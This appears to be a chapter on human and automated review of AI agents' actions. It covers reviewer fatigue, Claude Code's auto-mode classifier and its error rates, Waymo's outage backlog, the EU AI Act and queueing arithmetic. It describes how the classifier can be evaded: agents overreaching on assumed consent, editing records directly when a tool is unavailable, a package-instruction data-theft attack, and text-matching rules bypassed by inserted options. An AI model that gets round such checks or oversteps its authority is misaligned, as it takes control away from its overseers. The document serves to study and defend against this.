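The extended rule treats h as fixed, but reviewers may catch fewer mistakes as their workload grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a June 2026 study by independent researcher Emre Turan, simulates this effect.

Turan labelled 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them chosen for their difficulty. He judged 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block. A guard program scored the risk of each action and escalated those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. After that, its chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

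The table gives the results for three reviewers with different capacities:

| Reviews before tiring | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three, the least danger got through when the guard escalated well under 100% of the actions. Escalating too few actions let the guard's own mistakes through, while escalating everything tired the reviewer.

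Turan assumed the fatigue curve without measuring it in people, and he acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but that doesn't establish the shape of the curve. In addition, two-thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous, compared with 1% of the retailer's, so the best escalation rates in the table would not suit the retailer.

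The retailer can still work out how much reviewer fatigue it could tolerate. Its reviewers currently see 60 cases an hour, 16 of them dangerous, and stop 12. Suppose it raised its threshold so that the same three people saw 120 cases an hour, including 19 of the 20 dangerous ones. They would have to catch more than 12 of the 19, or 63%, to stop more than they do now. If halving the time for each case cut their catch rate from 75% to 60%, they would stop fewer dangerous cases than before, and honest customers would wait longer too. The retailer should try a new threshold for a few days and measure the catch rate before deciding whether to keep it.

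Another difficulty is that people may disagree about what counts as a mistake. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in his study three times, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Real staff might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers did.

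If the retailer's reviewers disagreed this much, the chance of being "right" would depend on who checked. Some cases can be checked against later events, for example when the real account holder disputes a refund. Others depend on judgement, such as a goodwill refund for a machine that broke a week after its warranty ended. For those, the retailer needs a written policy before it can measure whether its agent is calibrated.

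### Fixed rules and the agent's judgement

Fixed rules are best for triggers that the harness can test exactly and for cases where someone may be deceiving the agent. A thief who convinces the agent that a refund is legitimate also raises the agent's confidence in it, but a rule that requires review of every refund to a new card still applies. The retailer can set these rules from how often each kind of action has gone wrong and what the mistakes cost, without asking the agent for a probability. Suppose a wrong refund above $200 costs $400 on average, a review costs $2, and reviewers catch 75% of mistakes. Reviewing every refund above $200 then saves money if more than 1 in 150 of them are wrong.

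The agent's judgement is more useful for cases that no rule writer foresaw, such as when two policies contradict each other. The agent should be able to add a case to the queue but never to remove one that a rule put there. If it asks too often, it wastes reviewers' time, so the retailer should track how many of its questions change the outcome.

| Trigger | Decided by |
|---|---|
| The refund is above the limit or goes to another card | Fixed rule |
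| The account's email address changed in the past 24 hours | Fixed rule |
| The customer presses a button to reach a person | Fixed rule |
| The conversation runs far longer than usual | Fixed rule, if tests show that length predicts failure |
| The policy is silent, ambiguous or contradictory | Agent |
| Information is missing that the customer can't supply | Agent |
| The agent reports low confidence | Agent, once tests on past cases show that its confidence predicts mistakes |

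High confidence doesn't appear in the table because it shouldn't release an action that a rule has held. Even if tests showed that the agent's confidence was well calibrated on ordinary refunds, those cases would include few successful frauds, and the retailer might have recorded some of those frauds as correct decisions.

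## Putting an automated reviewer ahead of the person

A second model can check an agent's proposed actions where fixed rules and the agent's own judgement both fall short. It can block some dangerous actions and approve harmless ones that would otherwise fill the reviewers' queue. The best-documented system of this kind is Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), presents it as a middle path for developers who want to leave a long task running without turning off every check.

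### How auto mode decides

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to clean up a pull request, which is a set of changes proposed for a shared codebase. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness puts each tool call through a fixed series of steps, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

1. The user's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule prompts the user, and a narrow allow-rule lets the call run.
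2. Calls that only read something generally run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, apart from some protected files, because the user can review them later.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. A fast filter answers "block" or "allow" without any reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. Calls that it allows run immediately.
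4. If the filter flags a call, the same model reads the same text again and reasons before it decides. This slower check gives the final verdict.

The agent reads the code and edits three files without triggering a check. It then tries a force-push, which would overwrite the shared copy's history. The filter flags the command, and the slower check has to decide whether the developer authorised it.

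Anthropic supplies default rules for that decision, and companies can add their own in ordinary English. A hard rule blocks an action whatever the user has said, and the default hard rule covers sending private data outside. A soft rule blocks an action unless the user asks for that exact action. Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises the force-push, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. The classifier also has to judge what a command would do rather than how it looks, so when the agent runs a script it wrote, the classifier assesses the script's contents.

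### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and, in current versions, the project's standing instructions. The harness removes the agent's prose, because a line such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" could lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file could contain an attacker's instructions.

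In Anthropic's tests, restoring the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. The classifier missed the fewest cases when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Withholding tool results from an automated reviewer can make it miss forbidden actions. For example, a command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while an earlier look-up shows whose job it is. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, had nine models judge such commands. Even when the request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations without the look-up result and 4% with it. Anthropic has since partly addressed this problem by having the harness check for unsaved work before running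 a command that might discard it, and pass the result to the classifier.

The retailer would have to change this design in two ways. Auto mode treats the user's messages as a source of authority, but the retailer's user is a customer, who can't authorise their own refund. The retailer's automated reviewer should take its authority from the refund policy and treat the customer's messages as unproven claims. The reviewer also needs the order record to judge a refund. The harness can fetch the price, delivery status and any recent account changes directly from the database, and leave out text that a customer could have written, such as a note on a return form.

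### Refusal with a reason

When the classifier blocks a call, the harness returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route rather than a way around the block. In most current sessions, the reason is only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". If a force-push is refused, for example, the agent might add its changes as a new commit, which overwrites nothing. OpenAI's Codex handles refusals similarly. In the 10,000-action snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, there were 7 refusals, and the agent took a safer alternative after 4 and asked the user a question after 3.

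After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. If the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and its errors were independent, it would block three harmless calls in a row about once in 16 million tries. A run of blocks therefore suggests either that the agent keeps trying to do something dangerous or that the classifier lacks some fact about the company's systems. Anthropic says it is usually the latter.

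The limit also matters because every retry gives a dangerous action another chance to pass. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance of at least one success would be 43% within three attempts and 98% within twenty. Real retries probably succeed less often, because the classifier tends to classify similar commands the same way. Unattended sessions used to end at the limit, but now the action is refused and the session continues without asking a person.

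These limits would work badly for the retailer. Its conversations are short, and a thief can open a new one after two refusals, so the retailer should count blocks per account and per delivery address. A wrong refusal also does more harm there. A coding agent can usually find another route, but a customer whose old card has expired can do little except ask for the refund on a new one. The retailer should therefore send every blocked refund to a reviewer, without waiting for a third block.

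### How often it is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees: false alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions: misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also allowed some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged. Of the 52 real overreaching actions, the number missed rose from 3 or 4 to about 9. The sample is small and leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, since it contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards.

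In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, the user had said "clean up the PR" or had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that helped enough to justify worse results elsewhere.

Consent is even harder to judge when the user never states the limits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks with a clear aim but unclear boundaries, such as when a user asks to delete old files without specifying whose. Yang and colleagues later tested a newer version on the same tasks.

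| Published | Actions tested | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, Anthropic | Real overreach and real traffic | 17% | 0.4% |
| April 2026, Ji and colleagues | Tasks with unclear limits | 81% | 32% |
| August 2026, Anthropic | Dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | Not reported |
| November 2026, Yang and colleagues | Tasks with unclear limits | 54% | 37% |

Part of the 81% comes from actions that the classifier never checked. In that test, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't check. For example, when the command for deleting a file's record was unavailable, agents edited the record directly. Among the actions it did check, the classifier's miss rate was 70%. The retailer could leave a similar gap if its agents could write delivery notes unchecked and warehouse staff followed those notes. An agent could then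 redirect a parcel without using the address-change tool.

In the November test, Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 forbidden actions and 19 of 52 permitted ones, too small a difference to show that it could tell them apart. The main problem was missing information. Across Claude Code and two rival products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so a careful person reading the same text couldn't have known the limit either.

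Yang and colleagues then stated the limits in each request, for instance that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to one component. On the same actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 16 of 24 to 2, and its false alarms fell from 42% to 2%. The 16 comes from a second run without the stated limits, as the classifier's results vary somewhat between runs. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The limits came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than most real instructions would be.

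Choosing a stronger model for the classifier was less effective. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of the 24 actions, but only because the model refused every request for the slower check, and the harness blocks an action when it gets no answer. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. Codex's reviewer approved 16 of the 30 forbidden actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised and medium risk, mostly because it judged them small or reversible.

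For the retailer, the limits might read: "Refund only items on this customer's order that arrived in the past 30 days and haven't been refunded, to the card that paid." The harness should enforce the parts it can test exactly, so the automated reviewer can focus on checking whether the customer's story fits the record. The harness should also hold any action the reviewer rates as unauthorised, however small.

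### The retailer's queue

The March error rates come from coding, so the retailer would have to measure its own, but they show how much the false-alarm rate matters. At those rates, if the fast filter sent every flagged action to a person, false alarms alone would produce about 170 cases an hour, against a capacity of 60. Using both stages would reduce the false alarms reaching a person to 8 an hour.

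The automated reviewer would also flag about 17 of the hour's 20 dangerous actions, for a total of 25 cases. Adding the 24 large refunds an hour from the earlier example brings the total to at most 49, not counting cases sent by the other fixed rules. If human reviewers refused three quarters of the dangerous actions it flagged, about 38% of all dangerous actions would still get through. That is hardly better than the original 40%, but it takes 25 reviews instead of 60.

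The retailer could use the spare time to review actions that the fast filter flagged but the slower check released. There would be about 162 of those an hour, and only 2 of them (1.3%) would be dangerous, barely more than the 1% among all actions. At $2 a review, and with reviewers who catch 75% of mistakes, reviewing them is worth the money only where a mistake would cost more than about $210.

All this assumes that one action in a hundred is dangerous. If d is the share of dangerous actions, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate, the number of false alarms for each dangerous action caught is

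(1 − d)f / (d(1 − m))

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 910 | 48 |

If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, even both stages together raise about 48 false alarms for each true one. The retailer's reviewers would still get 8 false alarms an hour, but a dangerous case only about every six hours. Dangerous cases would again be rare enough to tempt them to approve everything.

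The same arithmetic makes a count of refusals hard to interpret. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, the software company Gusto reports at least one refusal in about 10% of its sessions and takes this as a sign that auto mode is useful. Gusto may be right, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would produce that figure if each session had 26 checked calls.

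### Harm in real sessions

In Anthropic's August 2026 comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The grading model scored severity from 0 to 10, with 7 or more counting as serious, and separately scored how explicitly the user had requested the action. Manual sessions did worse at every level of severity.

This comparison is limited because its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 6 serious incidents in 1,000 sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally harmful. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. The sample also includes only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

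The grading is also a problem, because the grader had to decide whether the user had asked for the action, which is the judgement auto mode's classifier most often gets wrong. If both models infer consent too readily, the grader would miss some of the actions the classifier wrongly allowed, and auto mode would look safer than it is. The result is still useful evidence from real work, and it agrees with the experiment in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 testers did, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the gap.

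### Objections to automated review

Automated review still lets some dangerous actions through. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that it is better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would have run. He describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a second package before running the tests, and the second package steals data. Outside adversarial testers have found other attacks that got past the classifier, and Anthropic has strengthened it in response. Willison would like more independent confirmation and prefers to limit what an agent can reach.

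Whether the remaining misses are acceptable depends on what the automated reviewer replaces. It is a clear improvement on no checks, and probably on a tired person clicking "yes". But Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure by hand, and some of its customers also keep manual checks. One engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode when working on live systems and verifies each call, and one at Nuro, a self-driving company, reviews comments on colleagues' code before the agent sends them.

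The retailer can follow that advice by applying its fixed rules before the automated reviewer, so that a refund above $200 waits for a person even if the reviewer doesn't flag it. Claude Code's ask rules work this way. But they match the text of a command, so a rule for commands that begin with "git push" misses the same command with an option between "git" and "push". The retailer's rules should test the amount and the card rather than the wording of the request.

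Another objection is that two similar models may make the same mistake, and when they agree, nothing alerts anyone. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging whether statements were true. If the models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false statements that both accept is

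p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each misjudge 20% of false statements and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 4% of those statements. That share rises to 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families using one method of reading the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which reduces the share to 8.2%. Halving one model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 would reduce it to 6.3%. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, mixing families made little difference to shared mistakes, and with another method it slightly increased them. The retailer should therefore choose the more accurate automated reviewer, even if it comes from the same company as the agent. Judging true-or-false statements is very different from deciding refunds, so the retailer should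 test this on its own cases.

A model can also be lenient towards its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate the same action as safer when it appears to be their own. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's instructions. Auto mode reduces the risk by judging the action in a separate request without the agent's prose, usually with a different model. This can't remove blind spots that both models share. The 17% miss rate already includes some of the effect of those blind spots, because a Claude agent had actually proposed the 52 actions. Tests with invented attacks may miss that effect.

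People may also trust the automated reviewer too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, in which people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. This hardly matters for most actions in auto mode, since nobody would have looked at them, but it matters more when a fixed rule sends a refund to a human reviewer who knows that the automated reviewer found no problem with it. Automated review also affects how closely people watch. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and the engineer at Nuro often runs three or four sessions at once. A mistake that gets through may therefore go unnoticed for longer.

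### Adding the layer after launch

Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code when people were already using the product, and existing features made this much easier. The harness already stopped tool calls to compare them with deny, ask and allow rules, so the classifier could become a second check after those rules, with the existing permission prompt as a fallback. OpenAI had a similar advantage with Codex. Its sandbox (a restricted area in which commands can run) already separated routine actions from those that needed approval, so the automated reviewer only had to take over answering the approval requests.

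Customers could also add this layer themselves by writing hooks. Before auto mode came out, the engineer at Nuro had built a prototype that sent each pending action to a small model, approved the routine 90% automatically and passed anything sensitive to a person on Slack. The retailer could do the same if all its agents' tool calls pass through one point in the harness that can hold or refuse them. But sending a tenth of its actions to people would mean 200 cases an hour, more than three times what its reviewers can handle.

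## Choosing reviewers and staffing for the busiest hour

Even with an automated reviewer ahead of them, the retailer's three reviewers would get up to 49 cases an hour, plus a few from the other fixed rules. They can decide 60 an hour, but cases arrive at uneven intervals, so some customers will wait much longer than that spare capacity suggests. A quick answer is also of little use if the person giving it can't judge the case or has an incentive to approve it.

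### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need to know the work they are judging. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with AI agents. The retailer should therefore pick people who have handled refunds themselves, and let them keep handling some so they don't lose the skill.

Formal qualifications don't guarantee a right answer. Waymo requires its remote assistants to hold a driver's licence, and checks their driving history, criminal record and colour vision. Yet when a car sent one assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", the assistant answered "No", and on that advice the car passed a stopped school bus. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, half of the assistants work overseas and need only a local licence, and the office asks whether this one had a US licence. A missing US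 licence is an unlikely explanation, because the NTSB, the federal agency investigating the incident, places the assistant in Michigan.

Reviewers also need direct access to the facts. The retailer's reviewers should be able to open the order, the delivery record, past refunds and recent account changes themselves, because if a customer has deceived the agent, its summary will repeat the false information. They need enough time to read the case and the authority to refuse a request without asking a manager.

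Reviewers must not be penalized for refusing a request. Suppose that approving a refund takes two minutes, refusing one takes six because the reviewer has to write an explanation, and the retailer expects 20 decisions an hour from each person. A reviewer who refuses more than five cases in an hour will then miss the target. Complaints from refused customers add to the pressure to approve. The retailer could let reviewers choose a reason for refusal from a list, drop the speed target, and judge reviewers on whether their decisions turn out to be right.

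### What official rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a design requirement for "high-risk" AI systems. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that develops the system) has to build oversight measures into it, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people overseeing it to:

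- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

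According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep its logs for at least six months.

These articles cover most of what a reviewer needs, but they don't mention time for each case or protection for people who refuse. "Necessary support" could include both, but a company might read it more narrowly. Neither article sets a maximum workload or a minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The evidence on approval supports them, since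 telling people to pay attention didn't reduce the vigilance decline, and Anthropic's testers approved more dangerous commands as a session went on.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, and the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment among the areas Annex III covers. An agent that pays refunds probably falls outside it, so the retailer would be following Article 14 by choice.

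In its framework for AI agents, Singapore's IMDA recommends approval at significant checkpoints and, unlike Article 14, regular audits of whether human oversight still works. It also asks organisations to define who is responsible for what, including among outside vendors. That would matter to the retailer if it paid a contractor by the case to supply reviewers.

### Utilisation and waiting time

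Utilisation is the share of reviewers' working time taken up by arriving cases. At 40 cases an hour and three minutes a case, the retailer has 120 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy two people. With three on duty, utilisation is 2/3, or 67%.

The reviewers are free a third of the time, but some customers still wait because four cases can arrive within the same minute, and reviewers can't work on cases before they arrive. The Erlang C formula estimates how long customers wait. It uses the number of reviewers, n, the average time per case, s, and the workload, a, measured in reviewers. Here n is 3, s is 3 minutes and a is 2.

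The first step is to work out how often all three reviewers are busy. The formula gives each situation a weight:

| Situation | Weight | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is busy | 1 | 1 |
| One reviewer is busy | a | 2 |
| Two reviewers are busy | a²/2 | 2 |
| All three are busy | (a³/6) × 3/(3 − a) | 4 |

The weights add up to 9, so all three reviewers are busy 4/9 of the time. A new case therefore has a 44% chance of having to wait. Calling this chance C, the average wait across all cases, including those that don't wait, is

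C × s/(n − a)

which comes to 0.44 × 3/1, or about 1.3 minutes. The chance of waiting longer than t minutes is

C × e^(−(n − a)t/s)

where e is about 2.718. The average wait depends heavily on n − a, the spare capacity. At 56 cases an hour, the workload is 2.8 reviewers and the spare capacity falls from 1 to 0.2. The average wait then rises tenfold, although the number of cases has risen by only 40%.

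| Cases an hour | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Average wait | One case in 20 waits longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 44% | 1.3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 70% | 4.2 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 56 | 93% | 88% | 13 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 60 | 100% | No stable figure | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The earlier examples sent reviewers 60 cases an hour, which is the most they can decide. At that rate, they can keep up only if they are never idle. They can't make up time spent waiting for a case, so the queue tends to grow for as long as the load lasts. The retailer should therefore plan for fewer than 60 cases an hour.

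### Comparing the wait with the reversibility window

Many cases can miss their deadline even when the average wait looks acceptable. Suppose parcels leave the warehouse 40 minutes after an order, and a customer asks to change the delivery address after 20 minutes. A three-minute review then has to start within 17 minutes. At 40 cases an hour, about one such review in 650 starts too late. At 50 an hour, 4% start too late, and at 56 an hour, 28% do, even though the average wait of 13 minutes is still within the limit.

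Who suffers from a late review depends on whether the harness held the action. The harness holds address changes on orders above $200, so if the reviewer is late, an honest customer's parcel goes to the old address. Changes on cheaper orders take effect immediately, and a late reviewer finds that the parcel has already shipped to a thief. This is why Besanson requires the deadline for a human response to fall while the action can still be reversed.

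Small refunds can wait longer, because the retailer can cancel them until they settle at midnight. Reviewers should therefore take address changes first. This shifts the long waits to cases where delay does less harm, but it doesn't reduce the average wait, since every case that moves forward pushes others back.

### Setting the threshold and the staffing together

The escalation threshold determines how many cases arrive, and the number of reviewers determines how long those cases wait. A retailer that sets the threshold before hiring reviewers may find that nobody can answer in time. If it hires first, it may have to choose a threshold that keeps the reviewers busy, whether or not the cases need a person.

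Both also have to suit the busiest hour. Suppose the retailer gets 40 cases in an ordinary hour and 80 on a Monday evening. Three reviewers would end that Monday hour about 20 cases behind. With five reviewers, utilisation would be 80% and cases would wait an average of 1.7 minutes. With three reviewers and a load light enough for the same utilisation, the average wait would be 3.2 minutes, because a smaller team is less likely to have someone free. For the same reason, the retailer should keep one shared queue unless some cases need a specialist.

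If the waits are too long, adding a reviewer can cost little compared with the delay it removes. At 56 cases an hour, a fourth reviewer cuts the average wait from 13 minutes to about 1. That saves the 56 customers a total of roughly 680 minutes of waiting for $40 in wages, or 6 cents a minute.

The retailer can also escalate fewer cases. Reducing them from 56 to 50 an hour cuts the average wait to 4.2 minutes. The retailer may lose little if it drops the cases right at the threshold, because reviewing one of them prevents a loss only about as large as the cost of the review. It shouldn't drop cases at random or relax the rules that protect against account theft.

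Refusing by default protects the retailer's money when reviewers are busy, but it suits only requests that customers can safely repeat later. Refusing an honest customer's address change sends the parcel to the wrong place. Some customers who are refused will also phone instead, which moves the work to another team.

Slowing the agents from 2,000 actions an hour to 1,430 also works, since it would reduce the 56 cases to about 40. Customers would then wait for the agent rather than the reviewer, so this is most useful for jobs that nobody is waiting for, such as the kettle recall, which could run overnight.

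### Waymo's backlog on 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the day, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion.

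Waymo's January filing to California's regulator (2026) gives the timeline. Some signals had failed by noon, and the company says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise well above normal. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or call them back.

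Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, so it doesn't measure the backlog alone. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says people had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

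*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effect on emergency services. It reports 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. came upon a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew, and a dispatcher who had phoned Waymo for help was still on hold ten minutes later. City staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. So the emergency line was overloaded at the same time as the remote assistants.

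Waymo and the city disagree about how much the cars got in the way. At a hearing in January, a company representative said the cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In its filing, Waymo mentions two cases in which first responders moved a car, while the city counts at least four and says its staff were too busy to record everything. The city accepts that it can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the outage. At least one obstruction wasn't caused by the later surge, because a Waymo car was already in the way when firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m.

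Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and that they had worked in smaller outages. But as the fleet grew, the same rule could produce many more requests at once. Since the outage, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for putting urgent problems first.

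Most of these changes reduce the number of requests or help Waymo react sooner. According to SFCTA, the company declined to tell the hearing when it would increase its capacity to respond. It also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published worldwide figures for remote staff and cars in February.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the outage exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Koopman thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. By Waymo's own timeline, it suspended service nearly an hour after requests surged. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Suspending service earlier would probably have left fewer cars on the streets, but it would not have cleared them at once.

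Before Waymo published its account, Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the company might have a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when they exceed capacity. Images from that evening showed some robotaxis blocking others, so the order in which requests were answered may have mattered. If a car at the front of a jam gets its answer last, the cars behind it can't move even after they get theirs. Smith's suggestion was speculation, but it is consistent with Waymo's later decision to add a system for prioritising problems.

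### When cases arrive together

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently, so one customer's request doesn't make another more or less likely. The power cut broke this assumption because hundreds of cars needed help with the same question on the same afternoon. The delays may also have created more requests, since a stopped car blocks other cars, which may then need help too.

The retailer could have a similar afternoon if a fault at its payment company led 100 customers to ask for refunds to a different card within a few minutes. Three reviewers together finish one case a minute, so the last of the 100 would wait about an hour and 40 minutes. Ordinary cases would keep arriving at 40 an hour, so the backlog would shrink by only 20 an hour and take about five hours to clear. Averaged over a ten-hour day, the retailer would have 50 cases an hour, and the formula gives a wait of 4.2 minutes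 at that rate. Customers tired of waiting may also open a second chat, which adds duplicates to the queue.

Erlang C is therefore useful for planning an ordinary busy hour, but the retailer needs a separate plan for events that affect many customers at once. The retailer should set an alarm on the number of new cases in the past five minutes, because the average wait looks bad only after a backlog has formed. Someone on duty should have the authority to slow the agents when the alarm goes off.

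Cases with a common cause may also need only one decision. Waymo can now mark a whole area as blacked out instead of handling a separate request from each car about its signal. The retailer's manager could confirm the payment fault and approve refunds for every customer on the payment company's list of failed transactions. A mistake would affect all of them, so the manager should check a sample of the list first. Any refund to a new card should still get the usual checks for a hijacked account.

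### Why faster work can lengthen the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) show in *Queue & AI* that giving reviewers an AI-written draft decision can lengthen the queue even when it reduces the average time per case. Most drafts need only a quick check, but a few contain errors that the reviewer misses and that later take a lot of work to repair, which delays the cases waiting behind them.

For a team that they treat as a single server, the average wait is

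ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × m

where ρ is utilisation, m is the average time per case and v measures how much that time varies (its variance divided by the square of its average). In their example, a task takes 1 hour by hand, with a v of 0.10. With AI it takes 0.85 hours on average, including repairs, but v rises to 1.25. If a new task arrives every two hours on average, the wait before work starts rises from 33 minutes to 42, although the average task has become 15% faster.

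The effect reverses when the team is busy. In the same example, AI shortens the wait once tasks arrive faster than about 0.76 an hour, because the time it saves then prevents a much larger backlog. Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers to illustrate the model, so the example doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real workplaces.

Suppose 95% of the retailer's cases take 2 minutes and 5% take 22. The average is still 3 minutes, but v is about 2.1, while the Erlang C figures above assume a v of 1. Applying the same correction to a team of three, which is only an approximation, raises the estimated average wait at 50 cases an hour from 4.2 minutes to about 6.6. The retailer should therefore record how long each case takes, including any later repair, and consider giving the longest cases to a separate person.

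Bartolucci and Vivo also explain why a sensible reviewer checks less when the queue is long. In their model, checking a draft is worthwhile only if its chance of being wrong is above

θ/(κK)

where θ is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, κ is how quickly checking removes risk and K is the cost of a missed error. Suppose that a missed error costs $100 and each minute of checking removes about 40% of the remaining risk, which makes κ about 0.5. At $40 an hour, a minute costs 67 cents, so the reviewer should check any case with more than a 1.3% chance of being wrong. If the delay to other customers raises the cost of that minute to $3, the cutoff rises to 6%.

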